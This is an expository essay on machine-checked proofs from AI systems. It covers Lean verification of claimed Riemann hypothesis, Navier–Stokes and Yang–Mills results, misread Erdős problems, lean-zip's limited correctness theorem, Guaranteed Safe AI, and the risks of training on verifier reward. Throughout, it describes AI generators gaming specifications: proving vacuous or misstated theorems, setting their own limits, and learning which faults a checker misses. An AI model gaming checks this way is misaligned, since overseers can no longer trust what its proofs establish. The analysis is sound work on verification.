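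Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib. Comparator and con-leche each confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. This rules out a trick in which the library redefines ζ or "real part" and proves something easier under the same name.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of the checks as he ran them. The results below come from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), as they stood on the evening of the release.

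| Checker | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files | Not stated |
| Nanoda | Accepted the full proof | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| Con-leche, newest version | Accepted the full proof | 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| Lean4lean, file by file | Accepted all files, five of them only with a higher limit on computing steps | Not stated |
| Con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean | Declined, because they did not support one type in the proof | Not applicable |

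The last row is not a rejection, because a verified checker can decline a proof it doesn't support and still be sound. By the next day, the communities listed con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the proof. Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, so the proof doesn't use native_decide or assume its own conclusion.

Compiling the library was the riskiest step for the people checking the proof, because Lean code can run arbitrary programs while it compiles. When Anthropic earlier asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he compiled it inside a sandbox in case it deleted his files. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the library and got the same exported proof, a 62-gigabyte file of plain data. The final checkers read only this file. Even if malicious code had tampered with the export,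 the checkers would still have tested whether the file they received proved a statement taken from a separate source.

The proof's origins might reasonably make people suspicious. Anthropic had gone public the day before, and Alpöge called the timing "horrible". Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. But Bailey and Carneiro wrote nanoda and lean4lean, and anyone who doubts the result can download the export and check it themselves with con-leche. The check takes under four minutes with 64 threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory.

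The extra checkers matter because claimed proofs of famous conjectures are often wrong. If a mathematician initially gave the proof a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct, and thought a wrong proof had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, then by the formula for false acceptance, a pass would raise the chance that the proof is correct only to about 50%. If a wrong proof had a one-in-a-million chance of passing, the figure would be 99.9%. The Collatz case had just shown that two ordinary checkers can't guarantee such odds against a proof built to deceive them, and a reader could not have found an exploit by looking through 17 million lines. The verified checkers are the best reason to think that there is no exploit, and the agreement of several others makes an undiscovered fault in the verified ones much less worrying. Xataka reports that Sutherland told *Scientific American* the chance of something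 odd was "approximately zero".

### A correct proof that nobody understands

According to Enter.co, University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet. Alpöge says in Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* that he has not mastered all the mathematics involved and plans to write it up properly.

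Some mathematicians object to presenting a result in this form. Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) complains that AI companies value technical validity above understanding and accountability. It also claims that no mathematician can confirm "with full certainty" that the proof is correct. Taken literally, that is true, but it is also true of long proofs by people, and the machine-checked proof compares well with those on certainty. Twelve referees spent four years on Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and would only say that they were 99% sure. Hales then spent more than a decade on a formal proof to remove the doubt.

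The complaint about understanding is stronger. Lean's specification covers whether the hypothesis is true, which is all a mathematician needs to rely on it in another theorem. Mathematicians also expect a proof to explain why a statement is true and to supply methods for other problems, and no checker tests for that. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. An explanation may still come, since Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already published a draft guide to the methods, and Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, expects people to find simpler proofs.

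The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires more than a formal check. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) explains that a solution must first appear in a qualifying publication, and that the institute considers a prize only after at least two more years have passed and mathematicians generally accept the solution. On 22 November the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved. Its president, Martin Bridson, has since told the BBC that the institute has made no decision about the prize, whose rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

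## Navier–Stokes, Yang–Mills and the Erdős problems: was the intended statement proved?

If a sound checker accepts a proof, the formal statement has been proved. A person must still judge whether that statement expresses the intended problem. That judgment was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, but few open problems have such a short and well-vetted formal statement.

### A theorem that is true for the wrong reason

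A statement of the form "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so if P can never be true, the statement holds whatever Q is. One example is "for every natural number n, if n is less than 0, then the Riemann hypothesis holds". Lean's natural numbers begin at 0, so no n meets the condition, and the proof takes one line. That proof is a function from proofs that n is less than 0 to proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, but it never has to return anything because no input exists. Lean's kernel is right to accept the proof, but the proof doesn't show whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

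Two contradictory conditions are easy to notice in a single sentence, but they can go unnoticed in a serious formal statement, which may have dozens of conditions spread over several files. An author can also declare variables and assumptions early in a Lean file, and Lean then attaches them to theorems further down. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) lists inconsistent variables placed before a theorem among the simple ways to make a worthless proof look believable.

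### Navier–Stokes: the right theorem, but a different proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, and its official description offers four alternatives. A and B state that smooth solutions always exist, while C and D state that they can break down.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without bound in a finite time while its energy stays finite. By the company's account, about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found the argument about 88 hours after the project began. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean.

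The description of the Lean code, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, states the two theorems in words. The first is that for every positive viscosity, there are smooth initial conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy lasts for all time. The second is the same kind of claim for a fluid whose motion is periodic in space.

The official description of the prize problem allows a smooth applied force in both C and D, so a breakdown under such a force can meet the terms of the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questions whether it does. The article also takes OpenAI's decision not to claim the million dollars as a sign that the company has doubts, which is a guess about motives. The result leaves open whether a breakdown can occur without a force, which A and B cover.

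The difficulty lay in the proof rather than the theorem. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, reported that the Lean code and the written paper do not contain the same argument. They show how this can happen with a school-level example. The claim is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof, which factorises the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked to write the same argument in Lean. At x = 0 that product is −1, but the left side is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof of the claim that uses the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The claim was therefore true, but the user's proof was still wrong.

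A model that translates written proofs into Lean usually revises its code until Lean accepts it. Lean accepts any code that proves the theorem, so the model can repair a faulty step or replace the whole argument, and it must do one of these if the written proof is wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues describe two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One is in a lemma that bounds a function, together with its first m derivatives, by the derivatives of another function F. The paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. The paper's argument splits F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k. Four extra derivatives gain four powers of the distance |k|, and solving the equation costs one, which leaves terms of about 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the number of pairs at a distance of about r grows in proportion to r, so together they contribute about

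r × 1/r³ = 1/r²,

and the total over all distances is finite. The Lean proof takes an extra derivative and adds up terms of about 1/|k|⁴ instead. Its bound is weaker because it demands more of F, but F is smooth and has derivatives of every order. Lean accepted the whole proof, so the weaker bound was enough for it.

The other mismatch goes deeper. To show that no smooth solution lasts for all time, it is not enough to construct one that breaks down, because another solution with the same start and the same force might stay smooth. The paper therefore takes two solutions and shows that they are identical. One step limits the effect of pressure on the difference between them. In a region of size R, let B measure how large the difference is and A how steeply it varies. With C a constant, the two bounds are:

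- Paper: (C/R) × [(B + 1)√B + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]
- Lean: C × [(√B + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)]

The last terms agree once the paper's last term is divided by R, but the other terms do not, and A appears only in the Lean version. The paper has an inequality relating A and B, but it goes in the wrong direction to derive the paper's bound from Lean's. The methods also differ, since the paper relies on a published theorem about certain integral operators, while the Lean proof instead uses a more elementary property of the same operators.

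OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. The two positions are compatible, and the result can stand even if the paper contains a mistake, provided that the Lean theorem matches the intended statement. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code gives no assurance that the paper is free of mistakes, though they do not claim to have found one. This matters to a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in other work, since Lean has checked only the five-derivative one.

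They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That theorem is about a method that would have to work on every possible text, and comparing one lemma with one Lean theorem is a much smaller task. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two suspect passages, it described the mismatch in a little over three minutes, although they found checking its answers by hand delicate and slow.

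### Yang–Mills: existence in a weaker sense

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions are extremely accurate. The Clay problem is to prove that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object, and then that it has a mass gap, which means it predicts no massless particles.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved existence. Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI also claimed a rigorous construction of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force, and a "unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". OpenAI left the release of the material to five outside physicists, including David Gross and Arthur Jaffe.

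Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the five declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, after checking that the formal statement in Lean corresponds to the existence problem. They published about a million lines of Lean code but held back the 1,147-page written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand". They judged the specification themselves and left the proof to the checker, which is how people are supposed to use a proof checker.

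Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, thinks they accepted the wrong specification and that the claim to have solved half of the prize problem is untrue. The official description, which Jaffe wrote with Edward Witten, expressly rules out a proof of what it calls weak existence unless it also establishes properties of the theory such as a mass gap. By Woit's account, the Lean code proves existence only in this weak sense and establishes no comparable property.

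Weak existence comes from a compactness argument. For example, the sequence 1.1, −1.1, 1.01, −1.01, 1.001, −1.001 and so on stays between −2 and 2, so a standard theorem guarantees that some selection of its members approaches a limit. The theorem does not determine whether that limit is 1 or −1, and another selection may have a different limit. To build a quantum field theory, mathematicians can start with a version on a grid of points and make the grid finer and finer. A compactness argument shows that some selection of these versions has a limit, but gives very little information about it.

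This matters because, as a reader of Woit's blog explains, the limit might be a free theory, in which particles never interact. The proof would then be a very complicated way to construct something simple. A free theory exists, but it isn't what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory, just as 1 and RSA-250 are factors of RSA-250 but not the ones anybody wanted. OpenAI's announcement does describe its theories as interacting.

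Jaffe and Witten, who published the official wording of the problem in 2000 and are best placed to say what it means, think more highly of the result than Woit does. Jaffe was one of the five who accepted the formal statement, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone" in the article that Mint carried. But their approval does not change the official wording, and an important milestone may still not qualify for the prize. Woit has the better argument about whether the proof meets the official terms. His blog is weaker evidence about whether it is valuable mathematics, because he called the material "slop" before anyone outside the group could read it.

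The physicists released the written proof later in November, after much criticism. Woit (2026), in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, says that their assessment of the Yang–Mills material mainly checks that the Lean code agrees with the claims in prose, and that their assessments of the other theories are highly incomplete. He also says that the "unified completion of the Standard Model" has no Higgs field, the part of the Standard Model that gives many particles their mass. If he is right, the press release claims more than the theorem proves, and comparing the Lean code with the manuscript would not reveal this.

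### Erdős problems: correct answers to questions nobody asked

Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand mathematical problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, published by Google DeepMind in January 2026, reports that an agent built on Gemini tried 700 problems marked as open on the list. The agent wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and a language model filtered them before mathematicians graded 200 of the answers.

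| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

In 50 of the 63 technically correct answers, or 79%, the agent had read the problem in a way that Erdős did not intend, which often made it trivial. Mathematicians writing for each other leave out conditions that seem obvious. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone copies the theorem without the word "positive", then 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ refutes it. A specialist would supply the missing word without noticing, but a search for any valid answer will find the counterexample.

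A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 flawed answers but kept all 50 that missed the point. The share of useful answers among those accepted would have risen from 6.5% to 21%, the most that better proof checking could achieve.

A careful list contains few misstated problems, but they can make up a large share of what a system solves because they tend to be much easier. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 formal statements are wrong in a way that makes them easy, and that a system proves 90% of these but only 2% of the rest. It will prove 45 misstated problems and 19 correctly stated ones, so about 70% of its proofs will not establish what was intended. The same arithmetic applies to false acceptance, except that here the errors are in the specification instead of the checker.

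In May 2026 Google DeepMind published *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, in which a system resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems (2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (8.9%). Formal proofs remove the largest category of failure from the January study. But if seven of the 353 Erdős statements had been wrong in a way that made them easy to prove, they could have produced seven proofs, almost as many as the nine reported. A person therefore has to compare each solved statement with its source, and should be most suspicious when the proof is surprisingly short.

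### Fixing the statement in advance

The simplest protection is to have someone other than the prover write the formal statement before any proof exists. Rute recommends challenge files, which contain a theorem with the placeholder "sorry" where its proof should be. Everyone can inspect the statement, and a prover who finds it too hard cannot quietly weaken it. Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, a large public collection of such statements.

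Comparator, the tool that volunteers used on the Riemann hypothesis proof, enforces the agreement. A user gives it the challenge file, the submitted proof and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator rejects the submission if the theorem differs from the challenge in any way, such as by adding an assumption or changing a definition that the statement depends on. An older tool, *SafeVerify*, does a similar job. In *Updates*, GasStationManager (2026) offers a project template that keeps theorem statements in a separate directory and uses both tools to check the proofs against them.

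Comparator cannot check whether the challenge file is right. If the file omits the word "positive", Comparator will accept only a proof of the version without it. Rute acknowledges this and notes that both tools need a trusted person to write the main statement. That person also has to trust the definitions it relies on. In the same discussion, the mathematician Joseph Myers counted over 4,000 lines of supporting Lean code in Formal Conjectures that were not yet part of Mathlib, so they had not been through Mathlib's review.

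Challenge files also suit famous problems much better than ordinary lemmas. Timothy Chow, another mathematician in the discussion, warned that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches some lemma in a preprint, even if the author is honest and helpful. The Navier–Stokes paper illustrated this problem nine months later. Its main theorem can be compared with an official wording, but nobody had published a formal version of its lemmas in advance.

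### Testing a definition by its consequences

Mathematicians can test a definition by proving facts that should follow from it, just as programmers test a function on inputs whose answers they know. Suppose someone defines a cap set in Lean as a set of vectors in which no three members sum to zero modulo 3, but forgets to say that the three must be distinct. Any vector added to itself three times gives zero, so only the empty set qualifies. An attempt to prove that (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set would fail and expose the mistake.

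Now suppose that the definition includes "distinct" but omits "modulo 3". The entries are never negative, so three distinct vectors cannot add up to zero, and every set qualifies. The four vectors still pass the earlier test, and the error shows up only when we test a set that the definition should reject, such as the four vectors plus (2,2). Tests therefore need examples that the definition must exclude as well as ones it must include. For a theorem of the form "if P, then Q", they also need at least one example that satisfies P, a requirement that would have exposed the vacuous theorem about numbers less than 0.

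Someone still has to choose the tests, and a wrong definition can pass all of them if it differs from the right one only in untested cases. Choosing tests is easy for cap sets, because mathematicians have decades of results to draw on, but much harder for Yang–Mills theory. The commenter on Woit's blog who raised the possibility of a free theory had never seen a standard list of checks that would convince people they had the right theory, and asked whether one exists. A mass gap would not be enough by itself, since other theories can have one too.

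## lean-zip and Guaranteed Safe AI: proofs about software and the physical world

Most software has no official statement of what must be proved, like those the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote for its prize problems. When a model writes a program and proves it correct, somebody has to decide what "correct" means, and the definition may leave out things that users take for granted. The main theorem about lean-zip, a compression library that Anthropic's Claude wrote and proved correct in early 2026, is short and true, but it leaves out some of these things and so guarantees less than it seems to.

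### What lean-zip's theorem guarantees

Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO wanted to see whether an AI agent could convert zlib, a widely used C compression library, to Lean. De Moura describes the work in his essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Claude wrote a readable Lean version, ran it through zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it. When de Moura published the essay in February, work had also begun on a faster version and a proof that it behaves like the first. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that the whole project took about 660 Claude sessions over two months.

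Let C be the compressor, D the decompressor and x a file. The main theorem is that

D(C(x)) = x

for every x smaller than 1 gigabyte, at every compression level. In other words, decompressing a compressed file returns the original. No set of tests could establish this, because there are far too many possible files to try. De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) summed up the achievement as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

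The size limit makes that last phrase an overstatement. Lean normally requires evidence that a function will finish. A programmer can supply it by giving the function "fuel", a counter that falls with every step and stops the function at zero. Claude chose enough fuel for files of up to 1 gigabyte, so the theorem covers only those. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit, and expects such artefacts to disappear as the tools improve. The limit is visible and does little harm, but it means the generator wrote part of its own specification. With the same freedom, a generator could set the limit at 0 bytes and make the theorem vacuous.

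In June, Lean (2026) presented a version in which the user chooses the limit. This could help against decompression bombs, small files that expand until they fill a computer's memory. But the new theorem guarantees only that D returns every file within the limit, so it would still be true if D ignored the limit and returned larger files too.

### A compressor that compresses nothing

The theorem would hold even for a program that compresses nothing. If C and D both returned their input unchanged, D(C(x)) would equal x for every file x. Requiring C to produce valid zlib files wouldn't help much, because the format allows a program to store data uncompressed.

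An obvious repair is to require C(x) to be shorter than x, but no compressor can meet that requirement for every file. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits, and the number of shorter files is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1.

At least two files would therefore have the same compressed version, and D could not return both. By the same counting, fewer than 1 in 512 files of a given length can shrink by 10 bits or more. Compressors are useful only because the files people keep are unusual, with repeated words and patterns. How well a compressor works on those files is an empirical question best answered with benchmarks, like the performance of FunSearch's packing heuristics.

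The theorem also covers only the compressed files that C produces. D may receive damaged downloads, files from other programs, or files built by an attacker, and the theorem would hold even if D returned nonsense for all of them. It doesn't limit time or memory either, so a function that is certain to finish may still take too long to be useful.

De Moura's essay gives the example of an encryption library that passes every test but takes slightly different amounts of time depending on the secret key. An attacker could work out the key by timing the library. A proof that the time never depends on the key would prevent this, but only if somebody thought to ask for one.

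He also suggests a way to cover more behaviour with less effort. An engineer and a model write a slow program that is simple enough to be obviously correct, and the model then proves that a fast program gives the same output on every input. The proof also covers damaged and malicious files, because the fast program must treat them exactly as the slow one does. Somebody still has to read the slow program, and the proof doesn't cover speed or memory use, which can differ greatly between programs with identical outputs.

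### What testing found

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* explains that Claude did the testing on a copy without theorems or documentation, because it might have given up if it knew the code was verified. Claude launched 16 fuzzers, which ran the code nearly 106 million times in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code but exposed two other faults.

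One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. Nobody had proved anything about this part. An archive records how much data it contains, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program. The standard unzip tool avoids this by first comparing the recorded size with the file's actual size.

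The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime requested n + 24, with the extra 24 for its own records. But a 64-bit computer counts only up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 before it starts again at 0. If a file claimed to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the calculation was

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stored as 23.

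The runtime therefore set aside 23 bytes, and the program could then write far more than that, overwriting whatever came next in memory. Attackers often use such errors to take over a program. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April, and such a request now produces an out-of-memory error.

No proof had failed, although the title of Gopinathan's article suggests that one had. Weissenbacher (2026) objected that both faults were in unverified code, and Gopinathan agrees in the article. The case reminded Regehr (2026) of testing CompCert, a verified C compiler, some 15 years earlier. According to Gopinathan, researchers found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisations. Which part had a proof won't matter to someone whose program crashes on a 156-byte file, but it should matter to developers because the two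 faults need different repairs. The archive code needs a specification. The runtime is part of the trusted base, and no theorem about lean-zip could have corrected its fault.

The clean result for lean-zip's own code is also weaker evidence for the value of proofs than it seems, because a Lean program without proofs might have done as well. The testing tools mainly checked for crashes and memory errors, and Lean, like Java, prevents most memory errors by design.

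### Properties that nobody wrote down

A programmer asked to write a compressor would not submit one that returns every file unchanged, so few people would think to forbid this in a specification. But a search does not add conditions that the specification leaves out, as the misread Erdős problems showed. The more inventive the search is, the more likely its programs are to differ from what the specification's author had in mind, in ways the author never considered.

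De Moura writes that a proof, unlike a test, "cannot be gamed" because it covers all inputs. A program that has memorised the answers to a test suite will fail to satisfy a theorem about every input. But the theorem can still be the wrong one, as it was when Google's agents improved a quantum program's official score without improving the program.

Proofs themselves have become much cheaper. The developers of seL4, a verified operating system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the code. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes an engineer's decoder for Zstandard, a newer compression format. At each step, the decoder looks up its current state in a table, outputs a symbol and reads some bits that determine the next state. The engineer stated four properties:

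- The table has the right number of states.
- Each symbol has the number of states that its frequency requires.
- No step leads outside the table.
- For each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of that symbol's states leads there.

Several language models could prove all four properties in about 20 minutes, although they had to rewrite the code that builds the table to make the proof easier. A fast decoder depends on these properties, but in most programming languages they would appear only in comments, if at all. The engineer knew which properties to ask for because he or she had studied how the format works. The decoder is still ten times slower than the standard tool, and none of the four properties concerns speed.

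### Verified software as a business

Several companies now want to use AI to verify software in general. Cade Metz of *The New York Times* describes &Truth, a Palo Alto start-up co-founded by Stanford professor Clark Barrett, and names Axiom, Logical Intelligence, Anthropic and OpenAI as others with this aim. Experts can take years to verify an application by hand, and these companies hope AI will do it in hours or days. Metz notes that somebody must first specify how the application should behave, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it.

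Some verified software is already in use. Lean describes one example, SampCert, a library that generates random noise to protect people's privacy in statistics. It has more than 12,000 lines of proof and runs in an Amazon service. Verified code doesn't have to be slow, since SampCert is over twice as fast as a conventional library for one common kind of noise.

AI has also sped up larger proofs. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify a safety check in Move, a language for financial contracts. The 39,000-line proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled the routine parts, but people had to supply the new proof strategies. In *lf-lean*, Theorem Labs claims that AI is improving at verified programming faster than expected and that this progress seems to be catching up with its progress on ordinary programming.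 This is the company's interpretation of its own evaluation, but it fits with the other cases.

*Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO announced an ambitious test, Signal Shot, in April 2026. The project aims to verify both the protocol of the messaging app Signal and the program that implements it. Signal is taking part, as is Max Tegmark, who represents the foundation. Messaging software must keep messages secret as well as deliver them correctly, so a theorem like lean-zip's, that the recipient gets back what the sender wrote, would leave out most of what needs proving.

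### Extending proofs to the physical world

Tegmark and others want AI systems to supply proofs about what they do in the world as well as about the code they write. David Dalrymple and colleagues developed the idea most fully in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that society already holds critical infrastructure to high safety standards, and that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. They want developers to have to show that a system is safe if it exceeds some level of risk or capability.

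Their design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI will satisfy the specification if the world model is right. *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper, adds hardware that would run only programs with suitable proofs, as a form of confinement. Dalrymple also designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme began funding research on all three parts in 2024.

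Lean-zip also had a specification and a verifier, but it needed a world model only for the computer, and even that model was slightly wrong. In Lean's logic, adding 24 to a number always makes it larger, but in the runtime the result could be 23.

Suppose that an AI drives a car and has to stop before it reaches an obstacle. A car with speed v that slows at a constant rate b travels

v² / (2b)

before it stops. If the world model assumes that the brakes always slow the car by at least 6 metres per second every second, a car at 20 metres per second needs at most 400 / 12, or about 33 metres. A verifier can then prove that an AI which always keeps 40 metres clear will never hit a stationary obstacle. On ice, where b might be only 1, the same car needs 200 metres. The proof remains valid, but it does not apply to that road.

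A quantitative guarantee has the same weakness. Let ε be the chance of harm that the verifier has proved when the world model holds, and let δ be the chance that the model doesn't hold. Then

chance of harm ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a billion but the car meets unexpected ice on one trip in 1,000, the risk of failure can only be guaranteed to stay below about one in 1,000. More work on the proof can reduce ε, but δ depends on measurements and judgement. δ also depends on the AI, because the AI chooses where to act. Like any search against a proxy, it tends to pick plans that look good because of the model's flaws.

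### Objections to the world model

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete symbolic rules of a programming language. Even with such rules, he thinks, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees. He is puzzled that leading advocates have mostly dismissed limits that practising engineers have understood for decades. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, applies a similar argument to biology. Scientists don't yet know what much of the human genetic material does, and the speaker compares the knowledge required to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

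These objections are strongest against complete simulations, and a proof often needs much less. In the driving example, it needs only a minimum braking rate that is low enough to be safe, not a theory of rubber or asphalt. Engineers have long relied on such margins, and a car could also measure its grip and slow down when the road gets slippery. However, setting a margin requires knowing which quantity matters and how bad it can get. People know this for brakes, but usually not for the effect of a new molecule on the human body or of a persuasive message on an election. In those cases, a cautious model that allowed for every possibility would forbid almost everything.

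Advocates accept many of the practical limits but argue that the past is a poor guide. They say that attackers are becoming much more capable, which makes weak assurances riskier, and that AI systems are becoming good enough at mathematics to do work that was once too expensive. Events since 2024 have supported the second claim. Proofs as large as those Claude and OpenAI's models produced in 2026 would have seemed out of reach to most people when Dickson wrote. But his main objection was about data and models of the physical world, and none of those proofs made biology easier to model.

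The FAR.AI talk supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this cannot replace work on the safety of AI itself, partly because a system restricted to such tasks would not be competitive with a generally capable one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that its approach could remain competitive. That is plausible for narrow tasks with well-understood physics, but a general assistant's tasks are not limited in this way, because its users may ask about anything.

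### Is checking really easier than making?

This debate rests on an older one about whether people can safely delegate work they could not do themselves. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth says this question explains much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, who has proposed ways for people to supervise more capable AI systems. As Wentworth understands him, Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to check, which would make delegation workable almost everywhere.

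The P versus NP question supports this view less than people often suppose. NP is roughly defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that most problems have this property. Some tasks are clearly easier to do than to check. For example, it is easy to write a program that stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

As with a solver's certificates, a user can get around this by accepting only programs that come with a proof that they stop. Lean has a similar requirement. Claude met it in lean-zip by using fuel, which limits the theorem to 1 gigabyte of data.

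Verification is harder when people do not know what to check. Wei gives the example of Instagram, which took a team of engineers years to code, though someone can quickly see whether the site is working. But successfully posting a photograph tells a visitor nothing about how the site stores passwords. A full specification would have to cover password storage and much more, and sceptics argue that writing one can take as much effort as writing the program. De Moura thinks it is usually less work than writing a fast implementation. Both can be right, since lean-zip's theorem fits on one line but a specification of everything users want from a compressor would not.

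Wentworth makes a similar point about ordinary goods, saying that his house is full of products with flaws that buyers fail to notice. Those who side with Christiano reply that the comparison should be with making the product yourself. Someone who can't find every fault in a refrigerator would have far more trouble building a better one, so buying it still makes sense.

That is a good argument for delegating to a manufacturer who wants satisfied customers, but it doesn't apply to a hostile generator. If the manufacturer were hostile, the buyer would need to rule out every serious fault, no matter how much harder it would have been to build the refrigerator.

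## Experiments on filtering outputs and on training with verifier reward

Training a generator on verifier reward can be riskier than only filtering its outputs, because training can teach the generator which faults the verifier misses, while filtering does not.

### Four ways to use a score

The simplest kind of filtering is best-of-n sampling. The generator produces n candidates independently, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

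Evolutionary search, as in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, also leaves the generator unchanged, but a trick that scores well can spread through later prompts until someone clears the pool of candidates.

Test-time training changes a model's weights while the system works on a single problem. *MELD* (2026) distinguishes this from test-time scaling, which uses more computation on a problem without changing the weights. The user needs only the solution and can discard the altered weights.

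More often, developers train a model on verifier reward across many tasks and then release it for use on other tasks. The released model keeps whatever it learned from a faulty evaluator.

| Method | What the scores change | What remains for the next task |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | The choice of output | Nothing |
| Evolutionary search | The prompts | Nothing, unless someone reuses the pool |
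| Test-time training | The weights, for one problem | Nothing, if the user discards the weights |
| Training across many tasks | The weights, for all later use | Everything the generator learned |

Stroebl and colleagues point out that filtering can also supply training data for reasoning models. Developers sample many solutions, keep those that pass a verifier, and train the model on them. When the verifier accepts wrong solutions, training builds its mistakes into the model's weights. On very hard problems, as few as 1 in 100 accepted solutions can be correct.

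### How far each method shifts the outputs

Researchers measure how much a method changes a generator's outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P₀ is the original distribution of outputs and P is the new one, the divergence is

D(P ‖ P₀) = the average, over outputs x drawn from P, of log(P(x) / P₀(x)).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a generator used to give some answer 1% of the time and now always gives it, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

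Best-of-n sampling moves the distribution by at most

log n − (n − 1)/n.

Each possible output has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of outputs that score lower. A single random output is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n outputs has a rank with density nuⁿ⁻¹, so outputs at the very top become n times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of nuⁿ⁻¹ gives the formula. Ties make the true figure smaller, because choosing at random between tied outputs does not favour either.

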